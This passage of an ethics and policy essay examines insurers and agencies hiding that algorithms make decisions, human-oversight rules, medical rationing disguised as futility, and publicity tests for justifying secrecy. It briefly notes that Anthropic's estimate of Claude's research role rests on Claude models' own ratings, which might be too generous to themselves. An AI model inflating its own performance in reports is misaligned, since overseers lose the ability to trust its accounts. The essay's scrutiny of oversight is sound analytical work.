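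California's wording is stricter because the law specifies who must make the refusal. Cigna argued that it complied because PxDx let its doctors approve or deny each claim. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument for the purposes of its ruling, because the plaintiffs alleged that the algorithm made the refusals. The amendment that expressly covers AI came after the refusals in the lawsuit.

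None of these rules sets a minimum review time or requires companies to test their reviewers with planted errors. A medical director in Arizona must use independent judgement, but to check this, an inspector would need to look at workloads and records of disagreement. The Texas rule avoids this difficulty by keeping software out of refusals altogether, but an insurer could argue that software which only sorts cases or summarizes files has not made any part of the decision.

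The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green (2022) doubts that human oversight rules work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he reviewed 41 policies, which took three approaches. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that officials remain free to overrule the machine, and some required human oversight to be "meaningful".

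Green found two problems with these policies. The research suggested that people can't reliably do the job the policies give them, because they often miss an algorithm's mistakes and may overrule it when it is right. The policies also make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because an agency can point to its human overseer when somebody objects. Vendors and senior officials then escape responsibility, and the front-line official takes the blame.

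He proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm before they adopt one. They would need evidence that it suits the task and that people can oversee it effectively, and the public could review and reject the plan. This moves the burden of proof to the institution, which has the records. The requirement would probably have exposed a process that allowed 1.2 seconds per case without the need for a leaked spreadsheet.

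Green's evidence supports this remedy better than it supports a general claim that people can't oversee machines. The staff of the child-welfare hotline, for example, noticed some wrong scores. His review also covers government policies, not insurers, and most of the experiments it draws on tested particular tasks with older software.

Even ineffective promises of human judgement can eventually expose the institutions that break them, a use that Green's argument leaves out. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth, and the claim that Cigna breached its duties to patients, rest on documents in which the insurers said that doctors or clinical staff would decide. If the companies had announced that software would make the decisions, those plaintiffs would have had much less to sue over, and the public would know less about how either system worked. However, the patients in both cases had to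 wait years for that exposure, and journalists had to find the internal documents first.

### A transfer that a company announced

Institutions do not always hide how much work they have handed over to AI. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

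Of these cases, this one comes closest to an open transfer. Anthropic said what had moved and how quickly, and it did not describe Claude as an assistant to people who led all the work. The public learned about the change within weeks, while Cigna's customers waited more than a decade for a detailed account of PxDx.

Anthropic had little reason to hide the change, though. Evidence that Claude can lead research may impress customers and investors, whereas an insurer gains nothing by advertising that its doctors spend a second on each claim. Few people regard the choice of the next machine-learning experiment as sacred, and nobody is denied treatment or benefits when Claude makes it. The example shows that a company may be open when openness does it little harm or is profitable, but it is weak evidence of what a hospital or a welfare office would do.

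Anthropic's estimate of how much it relies on Claude also depends on ratings by Claude models, which might be too generous to themselves or too strict. Outsiders could provide better evidence by taking an independent sample of projects and asking who chose the experiments and who interpreted the results.

Claude led 26 percent of the company's research "under human supervision", but that phrase, like a medical director's signature, leaves doubt about how much people checked. If supervisors thoroughly checked half of the work Claude led, about 13 percent of the company's research went ahead on Claude's judgement. If they checked a tenth, about 23 percent did. The transfer of leadership was disclosed, but the 26 percent figure is compatible with either case, so it is uncertain how much real authority people kept.

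An open transfer also has to be accepted, and there is less evidence that this one was. Anthropic can accept the change for its own laboratory, where managers can presumably reverse it. But people outside the company may live with the systems this research produces. By publishing the estimate, Anthropic told them about the transfer but did not ask for their agreement.

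## Whether concealment can be justified

In *Matters of Life and Death* (2001), Orentlicher, who saw managed care as a tragic choice, argues that doctors are sometimes justified in telling patients that a treatment would be futile when the real objection is its cost. He defends this concealment with the idea that people sometimes accept a practice that nobody has asked them to approve.

### Futility as a disguise

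The word "futile" can hide value judgements because it has several meanings. In Francis's first example, an antibiotic will not work against a virus, which is a fact. In his second, life support keeps a permanently unconscious patient alive, but some people think this isn't worth doing. In his third, treatment can prolong the life of a baby born without most of its brain, but perhaps at too great a cost to the state. Doctors have special expertise only in factual judgements. An article in Health Progress, a Catholic health-care journal, uses the term "normative futility" for judgements that depend on values.

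Orentlicher thinks very few of the treatments doctors now provide are truly futile. His test for futility, which Gibson quotes in *Making Choices*, is whether doctors would still refuse the treatment if it were inexpensive. If they would give a patient a $5 drug but refuse a $50,000 drug with the same effect, they are refusing because of the price.

Orentlicher considers several reasons why doctors might disguise rationing as a judgment that treatment is futile. Some American states require clear and convincing evidence of a patient's wishes before doctors can withdraw life support, and a doctor who calls the treatment futile might avoid that rule. But Orentlicher believes doctors mostly use the word for patients who are dying or permanently unconscious, for whom the rule tends to be less strict. He thinks a better reason is that it is hard to tell someone the hospital has chosen to care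 for other people instead. He also thinks open rationing causes social conflict.

Concealing rationing from patients can be humane. A dying patient may gain nothing from learning that treatment was withheld because of its cost. But some patients could use the information. Coby Howard's family tried to raise money for his transplant because they knew that Oregon wouldn't pay for it. If they had believed that a transplant was useless, they would have had no reason to raise money, appeal or complain to a legislator.

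Francis makes a similar objection. Patients and families can't easily challenge a decision that looks technical, and discrimination against disabled, elderly or disadvantaged patients may go unnoticed. The doctors might be rationing fairly, but she says that without public scrutiny "we cannot be sure" that they aren't adding deceit to injustice.

She also suggests that the disguise may increase demand for treatment, because people learn to think of all care as desirable until a doctor calls it futile. Patients are less likely to want resuscitation, for example, when they understand what it involves and how likely they are to survive. A hospital that avoids explaining this may therefore have to refuse treatment to patients who would have declined it themselves.

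Orentlicher answers the charge of deceit by suggesting that society may have tacitly authorized it. He takes this idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok, who argued in *Lying* (1978) that people can sometimes agree in advance to a deception. Drivers accept that the police use unmarked cars, for instance. Francis replies that undercover policing protects everyone, that the law monitors and limits it, and that the people it catches have usually done something wrong. None of this seems true of deceiving patients who need expensive care.

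Gibson's more basic objection is that the public can't authorize the practice without making it ineffective. Unmarked police cars still catch speeding drivers when everyone knows such cars exist, but doctors can't use futility as a disguise once patients know about it. Orentlicher admits to "some incongruity" in defending a subterfuge in print, but hopes professionals can discuss it without the public becoming broadly aware of it.

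Gibson may slightly overstate her case. People who join a drug trial know that some of them will get a placebo, and the trial works because nobody knows who. Patients could similarly know that "futile" sometimes means "too expensive" without knowing what it means in their own case. But anyone who knew this would be foolish not to ask, and the doctor would then have to admit the real reason or lie directly. Trial participants, by contrast, agree not to ask, and they can refuse to join.

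Orentlicher also suggests that many doctors sincerely believe treatment is futile when they say so, and so aren't lying. Gibson points out that doctors who read Orentlicher's book will lose this excuse. Their sincerity also does little to excuse a hospital manager who set the budget and knows why doctors have become pessimistic.

Intensive-care specialists have since tried to use more honest language. In 2015 several American and European professional societies recommended that doctors call a treatment futile only when it can't have its intended physical effect. They suggested calling other disputed treatments "potentially inappropriate" and settling disagreements through second opinions and hospital review. The National Council on Disability, an American federal agency, goes further and favours independent boards whose decisions patients could appeal in court, though an appeal is of little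 use to patients who were given the wrong reason for the decision.

### Discretion without secrecy

Doctors can make rationing decisions case by case without hiding them. Mechanic prefers this to detailed rules because medicine is too uncertain for a regulator to write good ones. In one study he cites, surgeons operated to clear the neck arteries of 5 in every 10,000 Medicare patients in some American counties and 41 in others. About a third of the operations were inappropriate, but this did not explain the difference between counties. A regulator who cut back the operation only where it was most common would therefore have prevented many appropriate operations as well as inappropriate ones. Mechanic thinks a doctor can do better by knowing how much pain a patient will accept, what the family can manage, and how hard the patient wants to fight the illness.

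In *Physicians, Thou Shalt Ration*, the physician Peter Ubel shows how quickly a simple rule becomes complicated. Omeprazole treated acid reflux better than cimetidine but cost more. A health plan that wanted patients to try cimetidine first would need to know which drugs other insurers had already given them. It would also need exceptions for people who couldn't take cimetidine or had certain stomach infections, and a definition of "severe" reflux.

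One institution where Ubel worked had a simpler rule requiring a stomach specialist to approve every prescription for the expensive drug. The specialists got so tired of the phone calls that they told other doctors to write down that they had approval whenever they wanted to prescribe it. Human approval can therefore become meaningless even when no machine is involved.

These are good reasons to let doctors decide, but not to let them mislead patients about it. *Identifying Bedside Rationing* (Rhee, 2011) discusses a county hospital that can afford to send only six patients a year elsewhere for an MRI scan. A neurologist sees a patient who might benefit a little, decides to save the scan for someone who needs it more, and tells the patient that it is unnecessary. Rhee thinks the neurologist should say that the scan is unavailable, not that it is useless. The neurologist would still have as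 much discretion over who gets the scan.

Mechanic admits that this kind of rationing may erode patients' trust, because their doctor has to weigh their needs against other people's, and this could be a reason to hide it. But Mechanic also wants grievance procedures and the threat of malpractice suits to protect patients from bad decisions, and patients can use these only if they know that a doctor has withheld something. Orentlicher himself later favoured an arrangement that does not need to be concealed, with central limits on the resources available to doctors, who would then decide case by case how to use them (Orentlicher 2010, *Rationing Health Care*).

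### Lying and leaving things out

Doctors can't explain every consideration behind every prescription, so honesty must require less than full disclosure. Legal scholars have drawn useful distinctions on this question, because judges must publish reasons for their decisions and sometimes have reasons they would rather keep private. In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) lists the arguments others have made for letting judges be less than honest. One, which he attributes to Calabresi and Bobbitt, is that openly recognizing a tragic choice can be destructive.

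Schwartzman separates sincerity from candour. A judge is sincere if she believes what she intentionally says. Candour also requires her to volunteer a certain amount of information. If she has two reasons for a ruling, each sufficient on its own, and publishes only one, she is sincere, but people could disagree about whether she is candid.

In *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, Fallon (2017) distinguishes judges' obligations from ideals. Judges are obliged to believe their own arguments, to avoid deliberately misleading readers, and to make their reasoning intelligible. Ideally they would also disclose the moral and policy views that moved them, but they normally breach no duty if they don't. Fallon notes that if the Supreme Court justices had felt obliged to disclose everything in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case on segregated schools, they would probably have needed nine opinions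 instead of one.

Silence can still mislead. Fallon quotes the legal scholar David Shapiro, who asks whether a speaker intends an omission to give a false impression, or is indifferent to whether it does. By this standard, whether a doctor who prescribes cimetidine without mentioning omeprazole is at fault depends on what patients take for granted. If they assume that doctors always prescribe the best drug regardless of cost, the doctor's silence misleads them. But if the health plan has told its members that everyone starts on the cheaper drug, the same silence misleads hardly anyone, so the doctor can be honest without mentioning omeprazole.

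One could also argue that some people do their jobs better if they don't examine their reasons too closely. In *Beyond Candor* (1990), Scott Altman argues that judges who wrongly believe the law settles their cases may behave with more restraint than judges who see how much freedom they have. He is defending self-deception and doesn't claim that judges should lie. His argument doesn't apply well to rationing. The British general practitioner who thought that no dialysis unit would accept his patients was sincere, but if he had examined that belief, he might have discovered that the units now had room for some of them.

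### Whether the reason could be made public

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. This general test applies to principles, not to every detail, so it allows some secrets. A hospital can publicly adopt the principle "withhold care that costs too much for the good it does", as Britain's NICE more or less has, but not "tell patients that such care is useless", because patients would stop believing it.

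The result of the publicity test depends on how generally one states the principle. "Spare patients distress by any legitimate means" sounds acceptable in public and might cover the same lie. Some plans also fail the test without being unjust. If the police announce the date of a raid on the mafia, they will find nobody there, but this doesn't make the raid wrong.

The philosopher David Luban suggests that if publicity would defeat a plan, this is a sign of injustice only when the people who defeat it would have at least partly justifiable grounds. The gangsters would leave to escape the law. Patients who learned what "futile" meant would object because their doctors had misled them about their own treatment, which is a much better reason.

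John Rawls asks more of governments, holding that citizens should justify political power by reasons that other free and equal citizens can reasonably accept. One argument for this is that people have a strong interest in understanding and endorsing the rules that constrain them, and they can't endorse a justification that officials keep from them. Bok offers a more practical test, in which a person considering a lie should first look for an honest alternative and then ask how the lie would sound to a public of reasonable people, including those who would be deceived. The neurologist in Rhee's example fails the first step, because an honest alternative was to say "we can't offer you a scan".

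The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick took nearly the opposite view. In a passage from *The Methods of Ethics* reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he says it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and that people should keep this opinion fairly secret too.

Sidgwick contrasts lying with celibacy. It would be a disaster if everyone were celibate, but society can safely permit celibacy because most people will want to marry anyway. He worries that if society openly permitted useful lies, people would gradually lose their dislike of lying and tell harmful lies as well. A useful lie may therefore be acceptable only while few people know that anyone accepts it.

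Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend it, arguing that anyone who judges acts by their consequences must accept that secrecy sometimes makes an act right, even if this implication is unattractive. Brad Hooker had argued that moral rules must be suitable for people to know, teach and use to justify themselves to one another, and he replied to de Lazari-Radek and Singer in *Publicity in morality* (2010).

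Even if Sidgwick is right in principle, his argument is hard to apply to a health service because so many people would have to keep the secret. Suppose that 500 doctors know what "futile" really means, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of telling a journalist in any year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one talks within ten years is

1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99 percent.

Sidgwick's argument also requires the people who keep the secret to have better judgement than the public. Luban observes that wise people and leaders may both be few, but it doesn't follow that the leaders are wise.

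The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin offered a way to set limits openly without first settling such disagreements. In 1997 they asked how a health insurer could fairly refuse treatment when people disagree about values, and proposed four conditions:

- The insurer publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs within a limited budget.
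- Patients can appeal, and the insurer revises its decisions in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Somebody enforces the other three conditions.

Making the reason for a decision publicly available doesn't require everyone to agree with the outcome, or doctors to recite the budget to a dying patient. People can look up the reason or choose not to think about it, which meets most of Orentlicher's concern for patients' feelings. Disclosure doesn't prevent social conflict, as the newspaper campaign over Sutent showed, and people will disagree about which reasons are relevant, but patients who are denied treatment can at least dispute the real reason.

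An institution can publish its reasons without publishing every discussion that led to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of central banks by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, which found that experts with careers to protect are less likely to dissent when the bank releases its minutes. The political theorist Jon Elster recommends that people who draft a constitution argue in closed committees and then hold a public debate. An organ committee could similarly deliberate in private and publish its criteria and reasons, so that the public would know what the committee had traded away without knowing which members had changed their minds.

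### Consent to a hidden transfer of authority

Most of these defences help little when the secret is that a machine now decides. An applicant in the imaginary welfare office might take some comfort from believing that an official had considered her case carefully, but that belief would also stop her from asking for a proper review. Mechanic's case for discretion doesn't apply either, because it depends on doctors knowing their patients, and a reviewer with four and a half minutes and a machine's summary hardly knows the applicant. If the system understands her circumstances better than any reviewer could, the office can say so publicly.

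The office can defend itself by distinguishing silence from lying only if it has said very little, as in a letter that reads "we have refused your application" and doesn't mention who decided. A letter that carries an official's name and promises full consideration encourages the applicant to believe that the official fully considered the application. A director who knows that this belief is false, or doesn't care whether it is true, fails Shapiro's standard.

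Sidgwick offers the best case for a hidden transfer. Suppose the staff wrongly refuse 500 applications a month, the system would wrongly refuse only 300, and voters would forbid the change if they heard about it. A secret transfer would spare 200 families a month a wrongful refusal. It would also be easier to hide than rationing by hundreds of doctors. If only five people know, and each is as likely to talk as the doctors were, the chance of exposure within ten years is about 5 percent.

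Anyone who cares about consequences should take those 200 families seriously, but the office itself would have produced the figure of 300, and outsiders couldn't check it without learning what the system was for. Sidgwick's secret exceptions also have to stay rare, and every office with a good system could make the same argument. It also isn't clear that voters would refuse, since most people in one of Bigman and Gray's studies chose the computer once they could see that it succeeded more often. The office could run the system alongside its staff for a few months, publish both error rates, and then ask voters whether they accept it.

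An official might instead defend the human signature as a way to make people accept good decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which courts aim at peace but let everyone believe they aim at justice, because people then accept their rulings more readily. The plan fails Kant's test when stated that plainly, though a vaguer version about "legitimate goals" might pass. Luban's suggestion helps again, because people who learned the truth about the signature would object that they are entitled to know who exercises power over them, and that is a justifiable reason.

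Tacit consent is weakest when an office hides a transfer of authority to AI, because voters are then wrong about who is deciding. When a hospital hides its rationing, voters still choose the government that sets its budget, though with poor information. Consent to authority normally includes the power to withdraw it, and people can't withdraw authority they don't know they have given. Drivers who dislike unmarked police cars can ask their legislators to ban them, but applicants who believe that officials decide their cases have no reason to ask for the decisions back, so their silence is no evidence that they agree. By the time they find out, the staff who knew how to decide may have left.

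The strongest reply is that the public knowingly leaves much to experts and doesn't want the details. Few people know how engineers test a bridge or how a central bank chooses an interest rate, and most are happy with that. Citizens in many countries have a legal right to see government documents but use it less than one might expect. A minister could say that voters have asked the welfare office to decide applications competently, by whatever method works, and that an announcement about software would bore them.

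This is probably true of many decisions. If people have entrusted a task to an institution and don't mind how it does the work, they lose no authority they cared about when it adopts a new tool. But leaving the details to an expert is different from being mistaken about who the expert is. A patient who lets her surgeon choose the technique hasn't agreed to let somebody else operate. People also care who has the final say in some decisions, and hardly anyone Bigman and Gray asked about Jason's operation wanted the computer to decide alone. Where the public doesn't mind, the minister would lose very little by making an announcement.

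That still leaves people who would object if they knew but would prefer not to know. A legislature could respect this preference by specifying in law which kinds of decision a machine may make and who will audit its mistakes. Nobody would have to read the audits. The law could also allow some secrecy about how the system works. American agencies may sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, on grounds that the public can discuss and challenge. A welfare office could keep quiet about the signs of fraud that its system looks for, because dishonest applicants would use them to avoid detection. But that reason wouldn't justify hiding the fact that the system makes decisions.
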